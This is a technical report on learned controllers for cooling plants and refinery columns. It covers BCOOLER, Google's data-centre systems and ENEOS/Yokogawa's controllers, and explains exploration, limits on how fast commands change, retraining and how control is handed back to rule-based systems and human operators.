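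In a 48-hour comparison of four units, the PID loops ran several fans at an almost constant speed for long periods. The learned controller kept adjusting the fans in all four units, even though the team smoothed its commands by averaging each one with the previous four commands. It also tended to run the fans more slowly and open the water valves slightly wider. The PID period included a short burst of drastic changes in fan speed and valve opening, but the learned controller had no similar burst.

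A controller can stay close to its records and still look unfamiliar, partly because the penalty in the training formula compares actions one at a time, without accounting for their sequence. If a fan in the records stays at 60%, a policy that moves it between 55% and 65% incurs a penalty of only 0.0025 at each extreme, but an operator watching the trend on a screen would notice the difference at once. The penalty is therefore a better measure of the range of the commands than of when they will change.

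Favouring actions that are common in the records doesn't guarantee safe results either. Zhan and colleagues also built a small test facility, with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where they could try methods that were too risky for the data centre. One was Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the predicted value of actions that are rare in the records. Luo and colleagues place BCOOLER's uncertainty penalty in the same broad family of methods. In the test facility, Conservative Q-Learning saved energy but let the air supplied to the servers exceed a 22°C limit, while Zhan and colleagues' own controller kept to the limit. Each method ran for only six hours at each of three server loads, so the ranking is tentative, but the violations show that a controller that prefers familiar actions still needs a check on outcomes.

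Zhan and colleagues designed the system so that they could retrain the policy every few months on new records. If the learned controller has been running the rooms between retrainings, those records will contain more of its own commands and fewer from the PID loops. The controller could then gradually move away from conventional operation, much as BCOOLER did when its team dropped the old data.

### Deliberate experiments on a live plant

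A controller that always prefers familiar actions learns little about the others. If BCOOLER had never tried running fewer pumps, for example, its networks would have remained uncertain about the result, and the penalty would have discouraged it from trying. The team therefore had it explore, which means deliberately choosing actions other than the one it currently estimates to be best, to learn from the results.

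At each decision, BCOOLER chose at random whether to explore, with a 5% probability of exploring. It made a decision every five minutes, so about 14 of the 288 decisions in a full day of control were exploratory. These were 100 minutes apart on average, but because each draw was independent, two could occur in a row or several hours could pass without one.

When it explored, BCOOLER reversed the sign of the uncertainty term and scored each candidate as

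$$-\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E.$$

In the earlier example, candidate A now counts as if it used 295 kilowatts and candidate B as if it used 270. B moves ahead because its effect is less certain, and trying it would teach the networks more. BCOOLER did not simply take the candidate with the best score, however. It made a random choice in which the probability of candidate $i$ was

$$P(a_i)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\text{score}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,\text{score}_j}}.$$

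Luo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01. If the scores were in kilowatts, B's advantage of 25 would make it only about 1.3 times as likely to be selected as A. With thousands of candidates still available, even the highest-scoring one would have a tiny chance of selection. Luo and colleagues describe the exploratory actions as promising, which suggests a more selective choice, but they do not give the units of the scores, so it is unclear how widely selection was spread across the candidates.

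BCOOLER drew exploratory actions only from candidates that had already satisfied the action limits and the outcome filter, so exploration did not extend the range of possible commands. Exploration probably could not start or stop a chiller either, since hand-written rules made that decision separately.

Within those boundaries, exploration made BCOOLER much harder to anticipate. Even an operator who knew the networks' predictions perfectly could not have known when the next exploratory action would come or which action it would be. BCOOLER would usually return to the action it estimated to be best five minutes later, so a setpoint could change and then change back without any corresponding change in the weather or the load.

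An operator who saw such a move would have had to work out whether it was meant to save energy, a fault or an experiment. Labelling exploratory actions on the screen or restricting them to agreed hours could have settled the question. Luo and colleagues mention neither, and they do not report how much extra energy the exploratory actions used or how operators reacted to them.

Without exploration, BCOOLER would have kept learning from a narrow set of actions, and the facility manager expected it to match the rule-based controller within a few weeks. Exploration may therefore have shortened the period in which BCOOLER performed poorly, but without a comparison the size of any reduction is unknown.

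Few developers have let a controller learn this way on real equipment. Su and colleagues found in their review of power systems that the examples came mainly from low-risk settings, such as building energy management, where a bad action does limited harm. Google's 2018 server-floor controller was another exception. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), it started with little or no prior knowledge and learned a model of the server floor through "random, safe exploration".

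The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes recorded that the trial and error at Yokkaichi took place on a simulator, and none of the published accounts describes experiments with the real valves. The moves that worried operators were therefore probably ones the controller estimated to be best, rather than experiments. Excluding exploration from the live plant removes one source of surprise, but a policy learned elsewhere can still take actions that operators have never seen.

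### Discarding doubtful actions and reporting unfamiliar conditions

Google's data-centre controller had a simpler rule, at least as Gamble and Gao described it. It calculated its confidence that each of billions of potential actions was a good one, and eliminated those with low confidence.

Google's rule sounds stricter than BCOOLER's method. BCOOLER discarded a candidate only if it might break an outcome constraint. If only the energy use was uncertain, BCOOLER kept the candidate with a penalty, and the candidate became more attractive when BCOOLER explored. Google's rule as described would have removed it. The rule also seems to leave little room for exploration, which Gamble and Gao do not mention. But they did not publish the confidence threshold or how confidence was calculated, so nobody outside the companies can tell how many actions the rule excluded or whether it made the controller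 more regular.

None of these methods warns the operator when the effects of actions are uncertain. On an unusually humid day, the predictions of BCOOLER's networks might differ for every candidate action, and the operator would see only the final command. ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks required such a warning from their refinery controller, which, according to the Liaison Council's record, has to output the message "this is an unknown field" when it is outside its trained range.

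The companies paired the message with an accuracy target that required them to limit how often the system classified itself as inside its trained range when it was outside. This error is more dangerous than a false warning because the operator would trust the controller when there was least reason to. The record contains no corresponding target for false warnings, although operators may start to ignore a message that appears too often.

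The council's record classifies the controller as supervised regression, in which a model learns to predict known results from past examples. ENEOS (2021) said the system had learned the relationships between sensor readings and valve operations from past operating data and simulator data. Although the controller does not use reinforcement learning, the requirement is still relevant to that method because any controller that learns from data can encounter conditions its data did not cover.

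The system has since gone into routine use at the company's Kawasaki refinery, a different site from the Yokkaichi plant. After a two-day trial in 2021, it began running a butadiene extraction unit continuously in January 2023, monitoring 13 key factors and adjusting nine valves at once, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports that the system has also run a crude-oil distillation unit since January 2024, with 24 key factors, 13 valves and 930 sensors. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both units as in regular operation.

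A warning about unfamiliar conditions would be especially useful on the crude-oil unit, which switches between crudes. A crude missing from the training data could take the controller outside its trained range while conditions throughout the unit were changing. Preferred Networks reported that the controller kept the unit stable during switches between crudes. Neither of its announcements mentions the warning, so it is unclear whether operators at Kawasaki receive one, how often it appears, or whether the controller keeps moving the valves afterward.

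## Limits on how fast commands and policies change

A command that is within its permitted range and has a well-understood effect can still surprise an operator if it is far from the previous one. If a valve has stood at about 40% all morning, a move to 42% hardly needs attention, but a move to 75% does. Builders can prevent such jumps with a step limit, which restricts how much or how often a command may change.

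The policy can also change each time engineers retrain the controller. An operator who has spent weeks learning how the controller handles hot afternoons may find that it handles them differently after an update. Some training methods therefore keep each new policy close to the previous one.

A fixed policy can still issue abrupt commands. For example, it could open a valve fully whenever a tank's level fell below 30% and shut it whenever the level rose above 30%. Conversely, a controller could move its valves in tiny steps while daily retraining changed the positions they eventually reached.

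### Small and large steps in a cooling plant

BCOOLER could change its continuous settings, such as temperatures and flows, only in whole multiples of a fixed step. Luo and colleagues explain that the equipment was not precise enough to follow finer adjustments. If the step for a chiller setpoint were 0.5°F, BCOOLER could move it from 44°F to 44.5°F or 46°F, but not to 44.2°F.

There was also a largest allowed step. At each decision, BCOOLER drew trial values above and below the previous setting, at distances between the smallest and largest allowed steps. It drew them from a log-uniform distribution, which makes small steps more common than large ones. If $m$ is the smallest step and $M$ the largest, the probability that a trial step is no bigger than $x$ is

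$$P(\text{step}\le x)=\frac{\ln(x/m)}{\ln(M/m)}.$$

If the steps range from 0.5 to 4°F, and we ignore rounding to whole steps, a third of the trial steps fall between 0.5 and 1°F, a third between 1 and 2°F, and a third between 2 and 4°F. Half of them are within about 1.4°F (the square root of 0.5 × 4) of the previous setting, compared with 2.25°F if BCOOLER had drawn the steps evenly from the same range. The team wanted many candidates for fine tuning and a few for coarser adjustments.

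This made small moves more common among the candidates, but BCOOLER did not favour them when choosing. If it drew four trial values for a setpoint, there was an 80% chance that at least one would move the setpoint by more than 2°F. BCOOLER sent that value if it belonged to the candidate with the best predicted result.

An operator could therefore rely on the maximum step size. In the example, a chiller setpoint of 44°F must be between 40 and 48°F after the next decision. BCOOLER made a new decision every five minutes, so this guarantee weakens quickly. Three moves of 4°F would take the setpoint from 40°F to 52°F, its entire published range. The limit also covered exploratory actions, which came from the same set of candidates.

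Luo and colleagues did not publish the smallest or largest step for any setting, or say whether BCOOLER always kept the previous value as a candidate. If it did not, every continuous setpoint would have moved at every decision, even on a calm day with a steady load.

The published reward counted only energy, so it did not discourage changing commands. Suppose one candidate leaves the condenser-water temperature alone and is predicted to use 300.0 kilowatts, while another changes it by 4°F and is predicted to use 299.9. If the networks were equally certain about both, BCOOLER would choose the second, although the difference is far too small to matter. Five minutes later, with new trial values, it might change the temperature back.

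Engineers who design predictive controllers often prevent this by adding a charge for movement. The controller then looks for the lowest value of

$$E + w\,(a_t-a_{t-1})^2,$$

where $E$ is the predicted power use, $a_t$ is the new setting, $a_{t-1}$ is the previous one, and $w$ sets the charge. With $w$ at 0.2 kilowatts per square degree, a 4°F move has to save more than 3.2 kilowatts to be worthwhile, but a 0.5°F move only 0.05. The controller would give up some small savings in return for steadier commands, and someone would have to pick $w$.

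Averaging successive commands is a cruder alternative. Zhan and colleagues, whose controller ran two server rooms in China, averaged each command with the previous four. If a controller's output jumped from 60% to 70% and stayed there, a five-command average would change the fan setting in five steps of 2 percentage points, giving an operator about 20 minutes to watch the change build up. Averaging would slow a needed correction just as much.

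### Two hours between chiller switches

Some commands need a limit on how often they change. Chillers wear when they start and stop too often, so the BCOOLER team let them turn on and off at most once every two hours. BCOOLER made 24 decisions in each two-hour period.

This rule was poorly suited to networks that predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Suppose two chillers are running on a spring morning, each able to supply 400 tons of cooling, and the building needs 380 tons now and will need 390 in 15 minutes. A controller with a 15-minute horizon would stop one chiller to save energy, since the other could meet the predicted demand. By mid-morning the building needs 500 tons, but the controller is not allowed to restart the chiller it has just stopped.

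The team split the decision between two levels. The upper level used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run. These rules came from engineers' knowledge of how many chillers would be safe and from an analysis of the plant's history. The upper level passed that number and the current measurements to the lower level, where the networks and the search chose everything else. The team could have trained the networks to look two hours ahead instead, but this would have made learning harder, and the other commands needed a horizon of only 5 to 15 minutes.

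The number of chillers was probably the easiest of BCOOLER's commands for an operator to anticipate, because it followed written rules and a recent switch restricted further switching. Luo and colleagues do not say whether the two-hour limit applied to the whole plant or to each chiller separately. A plant-wide limit would have ruled out any further switch for two hours, but with a separate limit for each chiller, BCOOLER could still have switched one every 40 minutes in a plant with three.

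Switching a chiller on or off probably also led to changes in water temperatures and flows, because their best values depend on how many chillers are running. The limit on step size would have spread some of those changes over several decisions. Luo and colleagues describe no comparable time limit for cooling towers or pumps, so BCOOLER may have been free to start a second pump and stop it five minutes later.

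### Capped fans and valves on a server floor

*Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lazic, Lu et al., 2018) describes an earlier Google project that used a simple step limit. The controller set the fan speed and chilled-water valve opening in dozens of air-handling units on the server floor of a large data centre, issuing new commands every 30 seconds. The team capped how far any fan speed or valve opening could change from one command to the next, because large changes may damage the hardware over time.

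The cap applied from the start, while the controller was still moving the fans and valves at random to learn how the floor responded. If $u_t$ is a fan speed at step $t$, the next speed was

$$u_{t+1}=\max\left(u_{\min},\,\min(u_{\max},\,u_t+v)\right),$$

where $v$ is a random number between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, the cap is $\Delta$, and $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the ends of a safe range taken from past operation. Suppose the cap is 2 percentage points and a fan is running at 60%. After five minutes, or ten commands, it could be anywhere from 40 to 80%. But random moves up and down mostly cancel out, and the typical distance from the starting point, $\Delta\sqrt{n/3}$ after $n$ moves, is only about 4 points. After an hour it is about 13.

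Once the controller had learned a model of the floor, it switched to model predictive control and made a new plan every 30 seconds. Each planned command was

$$u_t=u_{t-1}+\Delta\tanh(z),$$

cut off at the ends of the safe range. The function $\tanh$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the planner could try any value of $z$ without moving a fan or valve by more than the cap.

Every command in the plan obeyed the cap, so the controller could account for the time a large change would take and start it early. BCOOLER chose one action at a time without planning later actions.

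The server-floor controller's objective also had no penalty for changing commands. It penalised deviations from the target temperature and air pressure, and the use of fans and water. Even so, Lazic and colleagues noted that the commands did not change often, because the floor was in a steady state most of the time. When they changed the temperature target, the floor reached the new value quickly and with little overshoot. A limit on the size of each change therefore need not make a controller slow, at least when it can make another change 30 seconds later.

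Random exploration under the cap also provided enough data to learn from. The team compared three models by letting each control the floor for about a day. In periods when temperature and pressure were close to target, the model trained on three hours of capped random moves had the lowest average cost, 110 on the team's own scale. A model trained on a week of records from the existing PID loops averaged 118, and one trained on three hours of data from a controller that always took the action it estimated to be best averaged 140. The PID records were less useful, despite covering far more time, because the loops had kept the floor too steady to reveal much.

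In another comparison, one day of the learned controller scored 117 on that scale, where lower is better, against 142 for a week of the PID loops. The PID loops did better only when the incoming water was cold and the servers were lightly loaded. The learned controller saved 6% in money, and about 9% when it directly controlled the air temperature in front of the servers. Lazic and colleagues did not publish the size of the cap or run the controller without it, so these results do not show whether the cap reduced the savings.

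### Small moves that open a valve fully

Small steps can still add up to a large swing, as Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara of Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology found in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (2020). They used Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, from which the two organisations developed the FKDPP algorithm later used at Yokkaichi.

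The equipment was a real training rig with three water tanks. A pump fed the top tank, and the water ran down through the middle tank into the bottom one. The controller had to hold the level in the bottom tank at 30% by adjusting a valve on the flow into the top tank. This is hard by hand because moving the valve takes time to affect that level.

Every two seconds, the controller picked one of five moves. It could close the valve by 3 or 1 percentage points, leave it alone, or open it by 1 or 3. The list itself was therefore a step limit. The reward depended only on the level $L$ in the bottom tank,

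$$R = 3 - 0.1\,|L-30|,$$

so moving the valve cost nothing.

Each trial began with an empty bottom tank and lasted 200 decisions. The team updated the policy after every trial and stopped after 30 trials, or about four hours. They repeated this training ten times. The trained controller brought the level into a 5% band around the target within 82 seconds, compared with 208 seconds for a PID loop, which overshot.

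To do this, it opened the valve fully at the start of the trial and began closing it before the water reached 30%. Opening the valve fully from the closed position takes at least 34 moves of 3 points, or a little over a minute. An operator who knew the list of moves would have had time to see the valve opening and step in, but could not have told from the list that the valve would open fully or when it would start to close.

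In a second version of the experiment, the same list of moves also failed to keep the level steady. The controller received one set of readings per decision, while the successful version received four, taken half a second apart. The level averaged 27% with a spread of 12 points. With only one set, the controller probably could not tell whether the water was rising or falling.

An operator also needs to know how often the controller makes moves. Yokogawa (2023) launched a service that runs FKDPP models on small controllers attached to individual machines, with control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds. At that speed, a limit of 1 percentage point per move would protect the valve from a single violent jolt, but the valve could still go from closed to fully open in one second, too fast for an operator to react.

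The published accounts of the two valves at Yokkaichi mention no limit on how far a valve may move at once, no smoothing of the commands and no interval between moves. These accounts are Yokogawa's customer story, Control Global's article and *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), which was written by staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC. The "rule-based limits" that Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials described may include a step limit, but he did not specify them.

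Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming chooses each action from a finite list. If the list at Yokkaichi consisted of moves up and down, as on the tank rig, the largest move would have limited how far a valve could move in one command. If it consisted of valve positions, the controller could have moved a valve from any position to any other in one command. Operators who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI had seen it operate the valves in unexpected ways, but that could have happened with either kind of list.

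### Keeping each new policy close to the last

Both algorithms take the last three words of their names, dynamic policy programming, from a method that limits how much the policy changes in each round of training. The policy here is a set of probabilities, one for each action the controller might take in a given state. To compare a new policy with the old one, the method uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

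$$D=\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)},$$

where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours actions that the old one rarely took.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value after subtracting $\eta D$, where $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty. If $Q(s,a)$ is the predicted value of an action, the solution for a single state is

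$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}}{\sum_b \pi_{\text{old}}(b|s)\,e^{Q(s,b)/\eta}}.$$

At its core, the update multiplies each action's old probability by a factor that grows with the action's predicted value, then scales the results to add up to 1. The algorithms in use add further terms and approximations.

Take a valve with three possible moves. Before the update, the policy usually leaves the valve alone, but the latest predictions favour opening it:

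| Valve move | Old probability | Predicted value | New probability, $\eta=4$ | New probability, $\eta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close by 1 point | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| No change | 0.50 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Open by 1 point | 0.25 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

With no penalty, the new policy would open the valve every time, but with $\eta$ at 4, the probability of opening rises only from 0.25 to 0.32. If the predictions were wrong, the next round can correct them before the policy has changed much.

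Repeating the update multiplies the factors together, so the policy depends on the sum of the predicted values from all the rounds. A bad prediction in one round matters less as predictions from later rounds are added. This is useful when data are scarce, and it helps explain how these controllers could learn in about 30 rounds.

The formula does not include the size of the valve move, so the new probabilities would be the same if the moves in the table were 30 points. The penalty makes the policy change gradually, but the policy can still command large, abrupt valve moves.

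Gradual changes in probability can also cause a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose the trained controller always sends the most probable move, and the predicted values in the table stay the same. With $\eta$ at 4, leaving the valve alone remains the most probable move for two rounds, and opening it becomes the most probable in the third. An operator would see the second round's controller hold the valve still and the third's keep opening it. After 30 rounds, the probability of opening the valve would be about 99.9%, although no single round had changed it much.

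FKDPP adds the "factorial" part, which splits the action into separate pieces, such as one piece for each valve. With three moves per valve, two valves have nine combinations and eight valves have 6,561. A factorised policy keeps a separate set of probabilities for each valve, so it needs only 24 for eight valves. If the policy chooses the valves' moves independently, the probability of a combination is

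$$\pi(a_1,a_2|s)=\pi_1(a_1|s)\,\pi_2(a_2|s),$$

and the divergence for the whole policy is the sum of the divergences for the individual valves. The penalty then restrains each valve's policy separately. It does not stop both valves from making their largest move at the same moment, which an operator used to working one valve at a time might find hard to follow.

*Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) first tested the algorithm, FKDPP, on a simulated factory for vinyl acetate monomer, a raw material for glues and paints. A plant like this has many reaction, feeding and recycling units, so the numbers of measurements and possible actions are very large. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), by Zhu, Cui and colleagues, tested a related algorithm on a commercial simulator of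 the process. This algorithm kept FKDPP's factorised actions and gradual policy updates but used a faster approximation to handle the many measurements. Without being given a model of the plant, it learned a stable policy that increased vinyl acetate output and performed about as well as an advanced model-based controller.

The penalty does not ensure that each new policy is better than the last. Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara (2021), in *Cautious Policy Programming*, point out that a policy can still get worse from one round to the next, which they call policy oscillation and regard as a possible danger on real equipment. Their remedy is to mix the new policy with the old one,

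$$\pi_{\text{mixed}}=\zeta\,\pi_{\text{new}}+(1-\zeta)\,\pi_{\text{old}},$$

and to choose $\zeta$, a number between 0 and 1, according to how much improvement the update can be expected to bring. For the update with $\eta=1$ in the table, a $\zeta$ of 0.25 would raise the probability of opening the valve to 0.32 rather than 0.53. They tested this on standard control problems and Atari games, where it traded some performance for stability.

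In *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) then applied the same kind of cautious update to the simulated vinyl acetate plant. Their controller learned a useful policy across a wide range of training settings, whereas the comparison method did well only in a narrow range. This would mainly help the engineers who train a controller, since they would need fewer attempts to find settings that work.

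The penalty on policy changes between training rounds benefited operators at Yokkaichi only indirectly, because training took place on a simulator and they worked only with the finished policy. Such a penalty also does not limit how much a replacement controller can differ from the one operators know.

### Retraining every day or keeping a version

BCOOLER's operators worked with its intermediate policies because the team retrained its networks every day. BCOOLER ran the plant on alternate days for about three months, so staff at each site may have used as many as 45 versions of it.

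Luo and colleagues describe no penalty or limit on how far one day's policy could depart from the previous one. The changes probably became smaller as data accumulated, because each day of control added about 300 examples, which is a tenth of the training data after ten days and a fortieth after 40. But even a slight change in the predictions can alter which of 100,000 candidates ranks first.

Luo and colleagues combined their checks on how a new model's predictions responded to a changed command, which covered a few dozen relationships, into a single score. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy the model, though they don't say whether every daily update had to pass. The test could keep out a model with implausible predictions, but it did not compare a model's commands with those of its predecessor. A more useful check for operators would run the old and new models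 on last week's measurements and list the commands that differ.

Frequent retraining helps because a cooling plant changes over time. Chillers lose efficiency over months and years as scale and dirt build up inside them, then recover immediately after a cleaning. When technicians recalibrate a sensor, its readings can jump by several degrees. A controller that kept using old networks would make worse predictions after such changes.

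After the exploration phase, Lazic and colleagues kept updating their model of the server floor, but only with examples whose prediction error was more than twice its usual size. They did this to avoid swamping the model with near-identical data from steady operation, but the rule should also have kept the controller's behaviour more constant while the model's predictions were good.

Staff at the Yokkaichi plant refer to a current model and a new one. Yokogawa used ENEOS Materials' data analyses and its information on how the AI had behaved in operation for the version that started in April 2022. Donepudi and colleagues write that the controller did not need retraining when it resumed after a shutdown, so Yokogawa may have improved a model that would have worked unchanged.

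A model that stays the same for months gives operators time to learn how it behaves, and if its replacement is planned, managers know when to warn them. But a replacement may bring many changes at once, and because replacements are less frequent, the model has to handle whatever happens between them. According to Sakura, the model controlling the column at Yokkaichi handled a year of seasonal temperatures and daily changes in feedstock, which suggests that it did not need daily retraining.

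When Yokogawa interviewed the staff, they were building a successor meant to hold the column's level within about 2% of its target rather than 5%. If the new model did not work, one of them said, "we can go right back to our current model". Operators would then return to a controller whose behavior they already knew, unless the column had changed in the meantime.

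## Returning control to rules and operators

Every learned controller has to stop at some point, either because something has gone wrong or because someone wants it off. An operator who must deal with the fallback that follows needs to know what triggers it, what takes over, what state the plant will be in, and how the learned controller starts again. The companies have published some of this:

| | BCOOLER sites | Google's data centres | Yokkaichi column |
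|---|---|---|---|
| **What ends learned control** | An intolerable constraint violation, a failure to generate any action, or a decision by either company | A violation of the safety constraints, or an operator's decision | An operator's decision, or planned responses to a malfunction |
| **What takes over** | The rule-based controller | A "neutral state" or the on-site rules | The DCS, with an operator setting the valves |
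| **What restarts it** | A person flips a switch | Not published | Not published |

### BCOOLER's switch

The rule-based controller was the default at both BCOOLER sites, so it was always ready to take over. BCOOLER's commands had no effect on the plant until an operator turned on AI control.

The controller turned off automatically when a constraint violation exceeded the tolerated amount or when the search produced no action because of a software bug or conflicting constraints. Luo and colleagues do not specify the tolerated amount.

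BCOOLER's safety margin widens as its networks' predictions diverge, so on a day unlike any in the training data, the margin could probably also rule out every candidate action. The rule-based controller would then take over when BCOOLER's predictions were least reliable.

If a software bug triggers the fallback, the plant may be running well, but after a violation it is already outside a limit and the rule-based controller has to bring it back. The rule-based controller could not always do so. It also violated the outcome constraints at times, at a rate comparable to BCOOLER's, and some of those constraints were too tight. Operators could therefore expect familiar commands after a fallback, but the plant might still exceed its limits.

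DeepMind and Trane could each also disable BCOOLER by hand if they were uncomfortable with its commands. They did not have to show that anything was wrong, so they could act on an odd command before anyone had explained it. Trane then had to turn AI control back on before BCOOLER could resume. This rule probably covered automatic shutdowns too, since the plant accepted BCOOLER's commands only after someone had turned AI control on. That is not entirely clear, however, because Luo and colleagues state the rule just after describing manual shutdowns.

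A manual restart keeps BCOOLER from repeatedly gaining and losing control. Suppose two limits conflict whenever the building needs more than 900 tons of cooling, and demand hovers around that figure all afternoon. With an automatic restart, BCOOLER could gain and lose control every few minutes, and the setpoints might jump each time. A manual restart also ensures that someone knows when BCOOLER resumes. But if BCOOLER stops at 2 a.m. and nobody turns it back on until 8 a.m., the plant loses six hours of savings.

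Some fallbacks resulted more from bad data than from bad commands. BCOOLER could fill a short gap in a sensor's readings with earlier values, and automatic checks caught many other faults. But the team found some data problems only by monitoring BCOOLER closely or by noticing that it had lost control of the plant. Operators therefore can't assume that a fallback means something is wrong with the plant itself.

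### Google's neutral state and smooth transfer

Six of the eight safety mechanisms that Gamble and Gao listed for Google's data centres deal with fallback or prepare for it. If continuous monitoring finds that the AI control system is violating its safety constraints, the system automatically fails over to a "neutral state".

Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state. It could be a fixed set of safe settings or another name for the ordinary rules, which they list separately as the backup for leaving AI control. Fixed settings would be easier for an operator to remember, but they would not change if the afternoon turned hot.

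Another mechanism is constant communication between the cloud-based controller and the data centre. The controller sends new commands only every five minutes, so if the connection broke just after a command arrived, the equipment could keep running on its last settings, and local staff might think that the controller had left them unchanged. A regular signal lets the local system detect a lost connection. Gamble and Gao do not say how long the signal can be missing before the backup takes over.

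Google also designed its failovers to be smooth, to prevent sudden changes. Gamble and Gao do not explain how, but control engineers commonly use two methods. One is to move a setpoint gradually from the old controller's value to the new one's:

$$u(t)=u_{\text{AI}}+(u_{\text{rules}}-u_{\text{AI}})\,\min(1,\;t/T).$$

Here $t$ is the time since the handover and $T$ is the length of the transition. Suppose the learned controller has set the condenser water to 66°F and the rules call for 74°F. If $T$ is 40 minutes, the setpoint rises by 1°F every five minutes, and an operator can anticipate the next change.

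The other method is for a feedback loop that takes over a valve or fan directly. Leaving out the rate-of-change term, the output of a PID loop is

$$u=Ke+I,$$

where $e$ is the current error, $K$ is a fixed multiplier and $I$ is the part that has built up from past errors. While the loop is idle, $I$ can drift to a value that no longer suits the plant. Suppose a valve is at 62%, the error is 4 degrees and $K$ is 3 percentage points per degree. If $I$ is 20, the valve jumps to 32% as soon as the loop takes over. Setting $I$ to 50 just before the handover makes the first output 62%, so the valve starts from where it already is. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

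A smooth transfer can be too slow after a violation. With the 40-minute transition above, the setpoint would have moved only a quarter of the way to its new value after ten minutes, even if the old value had caused the violation. A sensible design would use a faster transition after a violation than when an operator chooses to leave AI control.

A human override took precedence over any AI action. When an operator switched off AI control, the on-site rules took over the cooling, so an operator who distrusted the AI could stop it without running the system by hand.

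### Taking back two valves

Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that if things went wrong they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". For this column, normal operation meant a person setting the two valves through the DCS, so anyone who stops the controller has to take over the adjustments.

If the AI stops, the DCS keeps running, and operators should still have their usual screens and controls. Donepudi and colleagues write that Yokogawa's algorithm runs on a separate computer, called a Control AI Station, and exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a common standard for industrial software. Yokogawa also used an OPC connection in the 35-day trial.

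The published accounts do not describe what the valves do when control returns to the operator. If they stay where they are, the operator has some time to check the column before acting. Yokogawa said in its 2022 announcement that the companies had planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned, but it did not describe the plans.

Alarms and interlocks stay active whether or not the AI is running. The DCS also works with emergency shutoff devices and fire protection. The Liaison Council's diagram of the Yokkaichi project shows that interlocks and alarms are independent of the learned component and have their own inputs, so a fault in the AI's data need not affect them. The council used much the same diagram for all its examples, so the diagram is better evidence of the intended design than of the actual wiring. According to Chemical Processing, a plant's technical team checks that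 Yokogawa's model works correctly with the safety and alarm systems before the model controls anything.

Keeping the old alarms helps operators because a high-level alarm still means what it did before the AI was installed. But an alarm usually sounds after a reading has moved well away from normal, so an operator who waits for one starts late. The operator must still bring the liquid level back to its target while keeping the column in production, because an interlock can only block a dangerous action and a shutoff device can only stop equipment.

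Yokogawa has since used the same approach on a larger system. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes several coordinated FKDPP agents that control acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant. The agents are integrated with the DCS so that they can use the plant's existing safety functions. An operator might want to stop one agent and leave the others on. The remaining agents would then have to work alongside a person, which they may not have done in training.

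### The operating point that remains

Fallback immediately changes what controls the plant, but the temperatures, flows and liquid levels at that moment are those the learned controller produced. An operator who knows exactly what the rule-based controller does may still not recognise the state from which it starts.

Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours of data after each handover between BCOOLER and the rule-based controller so that the effects of one controller would not carry over into the other's results. This suggests that they expected the effects to last for much of that time. However, the two hours may include a generous margin, and they do not report measuring how long the effects lasted.

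A simple model shows what an operator might see. If the difference between the actual temperature and the one the rules would have produced starts at $d_0$ and shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, then after time $t$ it is

$$d(t)=d_0e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ describes how slowly the plant responds. With a starting difference of 8°F and a $\tau$ of 40 minutes, almost 4°F remains after half an hour, but only 0.4°F after two hours. A smooth transfer would stretch this out, because the setpoint itself would take time to reach its new value.

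Chillers are a harder case because they are either on or off. Suppose BCOOLER stops a chiller ten minutes before a fallback, but the rule-based controller would run it. Restarting it at once would cause the frequent cycling that the two-hour limit was supposed to prevent, but waiting could leave the building with too little cooling.

The hours that Luo and colleagues excluded from their energy comparison are probably the best existing record of how a plant behaves after a learned controller hands back control. Each site had around 45 handovers from BCOOLER to the rule-based controller in three months. Excluding those hours made sense for the comparison, but Luo and colleagues did not separately report how the temperatures and flows settled. Most of the handovers were also planned, so the data would be less useful for understanding what happens after a serious violation.

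An operator taking over at Yokkaichi would usually find the liquid level close to its target, but the valves could be in an unfamiliar combination. The controller also used less steam than manual control, so if rain disturbed the column just as an operator took over, the operator might have to add steam quickly from a lower starting point than usual.

Operators often take over when the process is hardest to control, even with conventional automation. Yokogawa said in a 2022 announcement that experienced operators at many plants have to halt PID control or APC and change the settings themselves when, for example, rain suddenly changes the air temperature.

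Operators at Yokkaichi also get less practice than they used to. They once adjusted the valves every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. After the controller took over, "the operator did not need to do anything", as Hiroshi Tanoguchi put it in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023). A casebook from METI, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, gives the expected saving as about 70 person-days of work a year. That work had also given operators practice in running the column by hand.

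By 2026, an operator who joined the plant in 2022 might never have controlled the valves manually through a winter. In Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, Masataka Masutani of ENEOS Materials named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's severe challenges. Automation helps with this, but it also makes the plant depend more on the remaining people who know how to take over.

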